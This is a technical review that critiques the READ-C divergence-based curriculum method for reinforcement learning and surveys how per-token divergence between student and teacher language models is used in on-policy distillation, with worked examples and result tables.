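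In Key-Lock, the predictor variant learned faster on average than the policy-change rule, even without counting the rule's overhead of 245,000 steps. Their confidence intervals overlapped, which Satici interprets as similar performance. Including the overhead reduced the overlap considerably, so READ-C's advantage over the policy-change rule depends largely on whether one counts those steps.

The comparison with random starts near the goal raises more doubt, because choosing those starts requires no divergence, teacher or predictor. The predictor variant performed about as well as this baseline and spent less time on its curriculum. In the dissertation's runs, it also reached a higher final score. These results do not fully support Satici and colleagues' conclusion that READ-C outperformed all three baselines in all their experiments.

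The proximity filter improved the teacher variant in both grid worlds, but in Parking the plain teacher variant did slightly better. Satici found that adding either filter to the predictor variant made little difference in Key-Lock. The teacher variant with the proximity filter had one of the lowest mean convergence times in Key-Lock. Because the random curriculum also started near the goal, this is some evidence that using the divergence helps more than nearness alone.

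The dissertation lacks a useful control, a version of READ-C that chooses at random among the states the learner has visited but is otherwise unchanged. Satici mentions that random starts near the goal worked better than random starts from the whole state space. READ-C might therefore beat a random choice of visited state, but the dissertation gives no figures for that comparison.

#### Runs that never converged

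A run of Key-Lock counts as converged once the agent scores 900 in ten consecutive episodes. This score allows 60 ordinary moves in addition to picking up the key and opening the lock. The plots of convergence times omit runs that never reach this score and show the share of successful runs above each box.

Averaging only successful runs can make an unreliable method look fast. Suppose one method succeeds in all 25 runs, taking 100,000 steps in ten of them and 300,000 in the other fifteen. Another method succeeds only in the ten quick runs, also taking 100,000 steps in each. The averages are 220,000 and 100,000 steps, so the second method looks more than twice as fast, even though it did no better in any run. Something similar may have happened in Capture-the-Flag, where the predictor variant without clusters had the best mean and median times but a very low convergence rate.

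The same problem affects Parking, where a run succeeded if the agent earned a reward of at least −15 for ten episodes in a row. READ-C's successful runs took fewer steps on average than those of the plain actor-critic, the standard method for this task, but a smaller share of its runs succeeded. Satici and colleagues reply that the agents in the failed runs were still improving, and that READ-C's average learning curves were higher. This is a fair point about average reward, but READ-C may still be less reliable.

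They also plotted only the fastest 80% of runs and lowered the target from −15 to −20. Most methods had equal convergence rates in this plot, and they concluded that the slowest fifth of runs explained the earlier difference. Satici's version of the plot keeps −15 but requires five episodes instead of ten. An easier target could raise the convergence rates by itself, and discarding the slowest runs removes the failures in question.

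Small differences in convergence rates could also be due to chance. If two methods each succeed about 80% of the time, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is roughly 22 percentage points with 25 runs each and 11 with 100. Satici and colleagues call the predictor with 100 clusters arguably the best version for Key-Lock, partly because its convergence rate was slightly higher than the teacher variant's. They also tried several cluster settings, training tasks and filters, and the best-scoring of many versions tends to look better than it is.

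### Why did the predictor beat the teacher?

If READ-C works because it finds the states with the highest divergence, the teacher variant should do better than the predictor, which only estimates the divergence. It did in Parking, but the predictor did better in both grid worlds.

For the grid worlds, Satici and colleagues argue that a predictor trained on a simpler task generalises better and captures more relevant uncertainty. For Parking, they suggest that continuous states and actions increased the predictor's error. They therefore treat the predictor's departure from the teacher's scores as an advantage where it did better and as inaccuracy where it did worse. Both explanations could be right, but they report prediction errors only for Key-Lock, so we can't check whether the error was higher in Parking.

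Satici and colleagues trained separate predictors on a simpler task, a task similar to the target, and the target itself. The predictor trained on the simpler task gave the best results in all three domains, although the one trained on the target would be expected to predict the target's divergence best. In Key-Lock, the other two predictors performed about as well as the teacher variant on average reward, but had worse mean and median convergence times than random starts near the goal. In Capture-the-Flag, they had the lowest convergence rates of all.

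The proposed explanation is that larger tasks produce more variable data, which makes the predictor less accurate. That may be true, but it cannot explain why the teacher variant also fell behind, because the teacher's scores contain no prediction error.

The extra training before each choice might explain some of the predictor variant's lead over the teacher variant, but not the differences among the three predictors, which all followed the same schedule. The gap between teacher and predictor in Key-Lock was small, so it could also be due to chance.

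Another possibility is that the exact score is a poor guide in the grid worlds, where dividing Q-values by their norm can almost hide a wrong choice of action. The predictor may smooth out some of these distortions. Parking doesn't require this division, so the exact score may be more useful there. This would fit the pattern of results, but nobody has tested it.

The dissertation's sorting step, which discards the link between Q-values and actions, raises a similar question. If Satici used this step in the 100-run experiments, as the pseudocode indicates, the score differed substantially from the paper's unsorted score, yet the methods ranked much the same in Key-Lock.

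Together, these results give little reason to think that a more accurate estimate of the divergence speeds up learning. Adding increasing amounts of random noise to the teacher's scores would test this directly. If learning slowed only when the noise became large, a rough estimate would be enough. If it didn't slow at all, the benefit would have to come from something else, such as varied starting points. No such test, independent replication or follow-up by another group appears to have come out by late 2026. Satici and colleagues said they would release their materials on GitHub upon publication.

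### What the step counts leave out

Satici and colleagues say that READ-C, unlike the policy-change rule, needs no training to generate its curriculum. This is true only once a teacher or predictor exists, and their counts leave out everything before the learner's first step.

For the teacher variant, the omission is large, because the teacher has to learn the target task first. Satici's experiments on skipping rewards give a rough idea of how many steps that takes. In Key-Lock, the median run of an ordinary deep Q-network needed 226,000 rewards, one per step, to reach its best score. That is close to the 245,000 steps counted for the policy-change rule. In Parking, the median run needed 431,000. These runs used a different network set-up, so the actual teachers may have needed a different number of steps.

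Whether the 226,000 steps for the teacher matter depends on how often one can reuse it. Spread over ten learners, they come to 22,600 each. For a single learner, the teacher variant makes sense only if a teacher already exists that one can query but not copy.

The predictor variant should take less computation, but neither the paper nor the dissertation counts the steps spent training the predictor on the smaller task. Someone also has to design that task, though Satici and colleagues point out that this happens only once per domain and takes less work than designing a whole curriculum by hand. That is reasonable for the grids, where a 10 × 10 version is easy to make. In Parking, the agent did worse with a predictor trained on a similar task than with no curriculum, and Satici suggests that similarity may be harder to ensure in continuous tasks.

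Satici also acknowledges that this set-up is infeasible for tasks that can't be simplified. One could instead train the predictor on data from early in the target task, but it would probably do worse without a good policy to compare against. READ-C also helped little on a 10 × 10 Key-Lock grid, because the agent learned the task quickly anyway. The method is therefore most useful for tasks that are hard to learn but have a closely similar, easier version.

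### What the convergence proof covers

Satici and colleagues also give a proof that READ-C's learner converges, meaning that its network weights settle as training continues. Satici describes this as the first such guarantee for curriculum learning, but notes that convergence may not always guarantee the best possible policy.

The proof covers actor-critic learners, which use one network to choose actions and another to estimate values. Both grid worlds use deep Q-networks, so the proof could apply only to Parking. Even there, its assumptions don't match the experiments well. It requires the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to shrink fast enough that the squares of all the rates have a finite sum. The listed settings give a learning rate of 0.005 and no schedule for reducing it.

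The paper relies on earlier work for the convergence of ordinary actor-critic training and argues that changing the starting state doesn't prevent it. The argument works backwards from the goal. A learner that starts at the goal has nothing to do, and one that starts next to it will sometimes reach it by exploring. The paper then argues that if learning converges from one state on a route, it also converges from the state before it.

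In the dissertation, Satici adds a derivation for the two networks. It assumes they have a single layer, while those in the experiments have four. It also requires the average squared gradient, which reflects how steeply the loss changes with the weights, to stay above a certain level. This is hard to reconcile with convergence, because the gradient of a smooth loss is zero at its minimum. Satici uses this condition to derive that the expected loss never rises and concludes that it must reach its optimum, but a loss that never rises can still level off above its minimum.

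The curriculum should do no lasting harm, because READ-C has only four practice stages and then trains the learner on the original task for as long as necessary. If ordinary training converges from any initial weights, it will converge from the weights those stages produce, provided that each stage ends. The same reasoning would apply if READ-C restarted from random states, or from those with the lowest divergence. This kind of convergence guarantee therefore cannot show that high-divergence states are good places to practise, or that the learner will converge any sooner.

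## How is the per-token divergence used in training language models?

When a language model generates text, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. A stronger model can serve as the reference policy because it can give next-token probabilities after any text, including text the learner wrote. Researchers now widely use the divergence between the two models at each token as a training signal. The divergence is a less reliable guide to where the learner needs teaching, because it can also be high where the stronger model does not clearly favor any one token or has information the learner lacks.

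### On-policy distillation

In the simplest form of distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher generated, so it isn't trained to continue from its own mistakes. *On-policy distillation* addresses this problem as DAgger does for driving. During training, the student generates the answers, and the teacher computes its own next-token probabilities at each position.

The usual objective is to minimise the learner-to-reference divergence, averaged over the positions in the student's answers:

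loss = average over answers of (1/T) Σ D(L(·|s_t)‖P(·|s_t))

Here L is the student's policy, P is the teacher's, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and s_t is the question plus the tokens before position t. READ-C puts the policies in the opposite order. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* cites earlier work in which on-policy distillation matched reinforcement learning on mathematics problems using a tenth of the computation. One advantage is that the student gets feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning often gives a single reward for the whole answer.

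### Estimating the divergence from one token or a few

A model's vocabulary often contains more than 100,000 tokens, and the exact divergence is a sum over all of them at every position. Most programs use only the token x that the student actually wrote. Hu (2025) describes three common estimators, called k1, k2 and k3, which depend on the ratio δ = P(x)/L(x):

k1 = −ln δ

k2 = ½(ln δ)²

k3 = δ − 1 − ln δ

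For example, we can treat the two moves from the square beside the pit in the small grid as a vocabulary of two tokens. The reference gives right a probability of 0.9 and down 0.1, while the learner gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The exact learner-to-reference divergence is 0.311 nats. The last column of the table is explained below.

| Estimator | If the learner moves right | If it moves down | Average | Standard deviation | Average push towards right |
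|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.405 | 1.386 | 0.311 | 0.88 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.082 | 0.961 | 0.434 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.636 | 0.311 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

On average, k1 and k3 give the exact value and k2 is 39% too high. A single value of k1 is unreliable, because it is negative six times out of ten although the divergence cannot be negative. Over 1,000 similar positions with independent errors, the standard error of the average would be 0.03 nats. One token per position is therefore enough to estimate the average divergence of a long text, but not to rank its positions by divergence.

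k3 varies least in this example, but not always. For learner A from the discussion of direction, which almost never takes the second of two good actions, k3 has a standard deviation of 2.8 and k1 has one of 0.55. The exact divergence is 0.58. In 98% of samples k3 is at most 0.18, and when the learner does take the neglected action it jumps to 20.3.

An estimator with the right average can still give the wrong training signal. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers*, derive the correct gradient, which is the average of k1 times the gradient of ln L(x), with k1 held constant. On-policy distillation usually follows this rule by treating −k1 as a reward. If a program instead draws a token and differentiates the estimator itself, the results are different:

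- The gradient of k1 is the gradient of ln L(x), which averages to zero, so the student learns nothing on average.
- The gradient of k2 is k1 times the gradient of ln L(x), which is correct, even though k2's value is biased.
- The gradient of k3 is (1 − δ) times the gradient of ln L(x). This averages to the gradient of D(P‖L), the *reference-to-learner* divergence.

The table's last column shows how strongly each gradient raises the softmax input for moving right; the correct value is 0.43. Only k2 gives the correct gradient when used directly as a loss, although it is a biased estimator of the divergence and the other two are unbiased.

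Another approach is to sum over the most probable tokens. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation* uses the teacher's top 16 and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. The rescaling makes little difference to training, but two identical models would no longer have a divergence of zero. If the top 16 tokens held 95% of the probability, the divergence would be −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05 nats, and it would be higher where the teacher's distribution was more spread out. Chen and colleagues keep the top 512 tokens and pool the rest into one extra category. Identical models then have a divergence of zero, and pooling cannot raise the divergence, so this version is safer for measurement.

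### When the teacher has no clear preference

Suppose a student model has to choose a connecting word at one position and a plus or minus sign at another. The teacher model gives four connecting words equal probability, while the student nearly always uses the same one. For the sign, the teacher gives one option a probability of 95%, while the student gives each about 50%.

| Position | Teacher | Student | D(teacher‖student) | D(student‖teacher) |
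|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting word | 0.25 each | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 1.22 |
| Sign | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.83 |

Both directions of the divergence rank the harmless habit above the mistake. Harmless differences also appear in real text. In a correct physics answer analysed in *DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the student gave some connecting words and formatting tokens a higher probability than the teacher did. The paper's training method rewards some of the student's departures from the teacher if the final answer is correct.

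The student's text can also make the teacher uncertain about the next token. In *Teacher Should Think Ahead*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) stopped student models partway through their answers, then had the student and the teacher each continue from the same point. The teacher's entropy fell steadily along its own continuation but not along the student's. High teacher entropy may therefore be a sign of muddled text as well as of several good options.

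*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation* examines what happens when students train on such positions. After ordinary on-policy distillation from Qwen3-8B, a student with 1.7 billion parameters had become more certain than its teacher. Its entropy was at least 1 nat at 6.8% of its tokens, compared with 18.5% for the teacher.

A toy experiment in the same paper replaces each model with a list of 80 options. The teacher's softmax inputs are random, except for five that are set to high values. The teacher's probability is fairly concentrated at a temperature of 0.3 and spread out at a temperature of 1. The student samples only from its own ten most probable options and raises or lowers the sampled option's softmax input in proportion to −k1. The student's most probable option changed 7.3 times on average with the teacher at 0.3 and 84.0 times with the teacher at 1, where the student's top ten never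 settled.

The paper attributes the instability to the learner-to-reference reward, but the limit of ten options may explain much of it. By a rough calculation, the decided teacher's ten most probable options hold about 97% of its probability, while the undecided teacher's hold only about half. The student's ten probabilities must sum to one, so even the best possible student gives each option about twice the undecided teacher's probability. Every reward is then negative, each sampled option becomes less probable, and options from outside the top ten keep replacing those inside. Language models have no such limit, but there is some evidence of instability in real training. When a three-billion-parameter Llama student trained by ordinary on-policy distillation, its reference-to-learner divergence stayed high and fluctuated at positions where the teacher was undecided.

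The paper's method, EOPD, keeps the usual loss at every token and adds the reference-to-learner divergence at tokens where the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8 nats. Late in training, the added loss applies to 15–20% of tokens. At the connecting word above, where the teacher's entropy is 1.39 nats, it would train the student to use all four words.

On six sets of mathematics problems, EOPD raised the share solved within eight attempts by 1.4 percentage points for a student model with 0.6 billion parameters, 2.4 points for one with 1.7 billion and 5.1 points for one with 4 billion. Average accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.8 points. Seven extra problems solved in three small competition sets of 30 or 40 problems each account for over two-thirds of the 5.1-point gain, although the 4-billion-parameter student also solved more problems in the three larger sets.

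The next table gives the 1.7-billion-parameter student's average accuracy on two of the problem sets for different placements of the extra loss.

| Positions with the extra loss | MATH500 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 39.1% |
| A random 20% | 67.3% | 36.9% |
| All | 67.6% | 39.4% |
| Teacher's entropy above 0.8 | 68.7% | 41.9% |

A general entropy bonus did not work as well. It kept the student's entropy at a similar level, but the student matched the teacher less closely where the teacher's entropy was high, and its accuracy on MATH500 was 66.9%. These results support using the teacher's entropy to choose a loss, but they don't show that a high divergence indicates a mistake, because EOPD chooses positions without using the student's probabilities.

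### Large disagreement and a confident teacher

Chen and colleagues do almost the opposite on problems the student cannot yet solve. Their method, TS-OPD, leaves out positions where the teacher spreads its probability over many tokens, because those positions give the student no definite choice to learn.

They first improved Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same problem, and used the result as the teacher. The teacher and the untrained student each answered 7,496 training problems eight times. TS-OPD then treats the problems differently according to the results:

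- If the student never succeeded but the teacher did, TS-OPD trains on the reference-to-learner divergence. It uses only positions that are among the 20% with the largest disagreement in that answer and where the teacher's six most probable tokens hold over 90% of its probability.
- If the student succeeded less often than the teacher, TS-OPD trains on the learner-to-reference divergence. It uses the tokens that the teacher rejects most strongly, and adds an entropy bonus where the student is much less decided than the teacher.
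- If the teacher did no better than the student, TS-OPD skips the problem.

Disagreement here means total variation distance, which is at most 1, so a single token with a tiny probability cannot dominate it as it can a divergence.

For the unsolved problems, Chen and colleagues put the teacher first in the divergence because, as with learner A, putting the student first gives a much weaker push towards a good token to which the student gives low probability.

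The next table gives average accuracy over eight sets of mathematics problems.

| Student | GRPO, no teacher | Ordinary on-policy distillation | TS-OPD without token selection | Full TS-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 26.0% | 27.0% | 27.6% | 28.9% |
| 1.7 billion | 39.5% | 39.0% | 39.8% | 40.5% |
| 4 billion | 51.6% | 52.3% | 52.8% | 54.3% |

The quality of the teacher mattered more than the choice of tokens. When Chen and colleagues used Qwen3-8B without the GRPO training as the teacher, the largest student scored 36.8% after full TS-OPD, down from 37.2% before any training.

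They also changed one setting at a time for the smallest student. Choosing positions at random reduced accuracy from 28.9% to 26.4%, and removing the confidence requirement reduced it to 26.7%. Both results seem to favour combining disagreement with confidence, but the version without token selection or the entropy bonus scored 27.6%, higher than all eleven altered versions. If each part helped by itself, removing one should not be worse than removing them all. The differences may be partly chance, since most of the results come from a single training run, or the method may work only with particular settings.

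The confidence test also allows some harmless disagreements. In the example above, the teacher gives all of its probability to four connecting words, so this position passes. Its total variation distance is 0.72, compared with 0.45 for the sign. Requiring 90% on a single token would exclude the position, but that change lowered accuracy to 25.8%. Chen and colleagues chose six tokens because a step in an argument can often be written in several equivalent ways.

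### Deciding when to replace a student's action

In tasks with many turns, a bad action affects everything that follows. In *UOPD*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) let the teacher replace some of the student's actions before they take effect. Each action is a whole response, with brief reasoning and a command.

Their main signal is the teacher's surprisal at the student's action, averaged over the action's tokens. This is a sampled cross-entropy, so on average it equals the student's per-token entropy plus its per-token divergence from the teacher. They also tested a version that subtracts the student's surprisal, which leaves k1 per token, an estimate of the divergence alone.

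The first experiment involved no training. A student with three billion parameters attempted 93 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, and a teacher with seven billion parameters chose one action in its place.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Attempts that returned to an earlier state |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 13 (14%) | 94% |
| One action replaced at a random turn | 15 (16%) | 91% |
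| One action replaced at a high-surprisal turn | 24 (26%) | 81% |

Timing may explain part of this difference. The high-surprisal turn was the first to cross a threshold that about a quarter of all turns crossed. If such turns are evenly spread, the first would come at around the fourth turn, while a random turn in a failed 50-turn attempt would come at around the 25th on average. The student would have had many more turns left to benefit from the help. The difference of nine successes is also only about 1.6 standard errors if the two sets of results are independent. A fairer control would replace an action at the same turn number regardless of its surprisal.

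UOPD sets its threshold so that the teacher replaces a chosen share of the student's actions. For the three-billion-parameter student, this share falls from 30% to 5% during training. The student imitates the teacher's replacements and trains on the usual learner-to-reference loss at other turns. The next table compares ways to choose the turns at which the teacher replaces the action. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and its score gives partial credit for a product that meets some of the requirements.

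| How UOPD chooses turns | Success in unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks | WebShop success | WebShop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's surprisal | 88.8% | 69.3% | 82.4 |
| k1 per token | 87.8% | 69.0% | 77.3 |
| At random | 83.8% | 64.6% | 77.3 |

This comes closer than most of the evidence to testing the divergence as a way to choose where to teach, and it includes the random control that the READ-C experiments lack. Choosing by estimated divergence gave a success rate about four percentage points higher than choosing at random in both tests, but the same WebShop score. With 134 tasks in one test and 128 in the other, a four-point difference could be due to chance. Choosing by the teacher's surprisal alone did at least as well, so there is no sign that subtracting the student's surprisal helped.

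Zhang and colleagues also prove a version of the performance difference identity for these replacements. Under any intervention rule, the gain in return depends only on the differences in Q-value between the teacher's actions and the student's. A high divergence is therefore useful only if it predicts a large difference in Q-value.

They also construct a case in which the divergence and the success rate fall together. Suppose a student chooses between two good actions and a bad one with equal probability, while its teacher gives them probabilities of 0.792, 0.008 and 0.2. The teacher succeeds 80% of the time and the student 67%. A small gradient step on the learner-to-reference divergence strongly discourages the second good action and moves some of its probability to the bad one, so the student succeeds less often even as it becomes more like its teacher. Training the student to imitate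 actions sampled from the teacher would raise its success rate from the first step. The harm is temporary, because enough training on either loss would still lead to the teacher's policy.

### When the teacher has more information

Some methods use the same model as student and teacher but give the teacher extra information, such as the correct answer or a supporting document. The divergence would be zero everywhere without this information, so a nonzero value may mean only that the student lacks a fact.

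*Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies this in agents that answer questions with a search engine. In one example, the student agent has found that Brooklyn Sudano's mother was Donna Summer and that Summer's funeral was in Nashville, but not where Summer died, so it should search again. A teacher that already has the place of death has less reason to search, so it may give a low probability to the student's sensible choice to search.

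They tested how common this is with 698 searches by a model with three billion parameters. For each search, they measured the average log-probability the teacher gave the query, with and without the relevant fact in its prompt. They counted a search as useful if hiding the supporting passages in its results made the final answer worse. Of 396 useful searches, 251 (63%) scored lower when the teacher had the fact. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so greater skill cannot explain the drop. This matters for using the divergence as a diagnostic, because a better-informed teacher can give a good action a low score.

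ISA-Distill first estimates whether the student can supply the fact without searching. The student answers a short question about the fact 32 times, and a curve fitted beforehand converts the average surprisal of these answers into an estimate, k, of how likely they are to be correct. (This k is unrelated to the estimators k1 to k3.) Two versions of the teacher, one given the fact and the other given only an instruction to look for evidence, then score the student's original action. For each version, ISA-Distill takes the log of the ratio of that version's probability for the token to the original probability, and limits the result to between −1 and 1. It then adds the two results, weighting the first by k and the second by 1 − k. The combined score can strengthen or weaken the reward for a correct final answer but cannot reverse its sign.

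The next table shows the three-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over seven question sets. The fixed mixture gives the teacher with the fact a weight of 0.2, close to its average weight of 0.16 in training.

| Teacher feedback | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| With the fact only | 41.2% | 1.92 |
| Evidence-seeking only | 43.3% | 2.97 |
| Fixed mixture | 41.3% | 2.13 |
| Weighted by k | 43.9% | 2.22 |

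The evidence-seeking teacher alone came within 0.6 points of the full method, but its student used nearly all of the three searches allowed. Estimating what the student knows therefore helped mainly by avoiding unnecessary searches. EviSD, an earlier method that gives the teacher supporting evidence without this adjustment, reached 42.6%. With a seven-billion-parameter model, ISA-Distill scored 0.8 points higher than EviSD, searching 7% less often on questions that need one fact and 3% more often on those that need several.

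### Does a high divergence find mistakes?

Better benchmark scores show that a loss works well in training, but the divergence is a good diagnostic only if high values coincide with mistakes. Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026) examined this in *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, using a copy of the student with extra guidance about the task as the teacher. In a sample of student actions, they marked the first clear error in each and compared the average divergence before, during and after it.

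The divergence was concentrated on the error when the teacher had taken the earlier steps of the task, but more of it came before the error when the student had taken them. The signal was therefore less precise in on-policy distillation, where the student takes those steps. In a related test, the teacher had to continue after the student had already made a mistake. An eight-billion-parameter teacher chose an appropriate action 80% of the time when it could write the whole action, but only 56% of the time when it had to complete one that the student had half written. This suggests that the reference's next token may also be a poor standard once the student has made a mistake.

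The choice of texts can also change which of two students seems closer to the teacher. *Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student for 40 steps on answers the student wrote as it learned. The paper then trained two copies of that student for 20 more steps, one on newly written answers and the other on answers the student had written before any training. It measured the exact student-to-teacher divergence of both copies on two fixed sets of texts.

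| Student | Divergence on the untrained student's texts | Divergence on the 40-step student's texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.774 | – | – |
| After 40 steps | 0.448 | 0.427 | – |
| 20 more steps on new answers | 0.404 | 0.370 | 26.5% |
| 20 more steps on the earliest answers | 0.370 | 0.400 | 29.4% |

In the first 40 steps, the divergence on the untrained student's texts fell by 42%, while over 99% of the sampled beginnings of those texts became less likely under the student. Ordinary on-policy training would seldom have returned to those beginnings, although the student still differed from the teacher there. The student with the higher divergence on the more recent texts was almost three points more accurate, so choosing by that divergence alone would have picked the wrong student. This advantage was measured with answers of up to about 32,000 tokens, and with half that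 length it was only 0.7 points.
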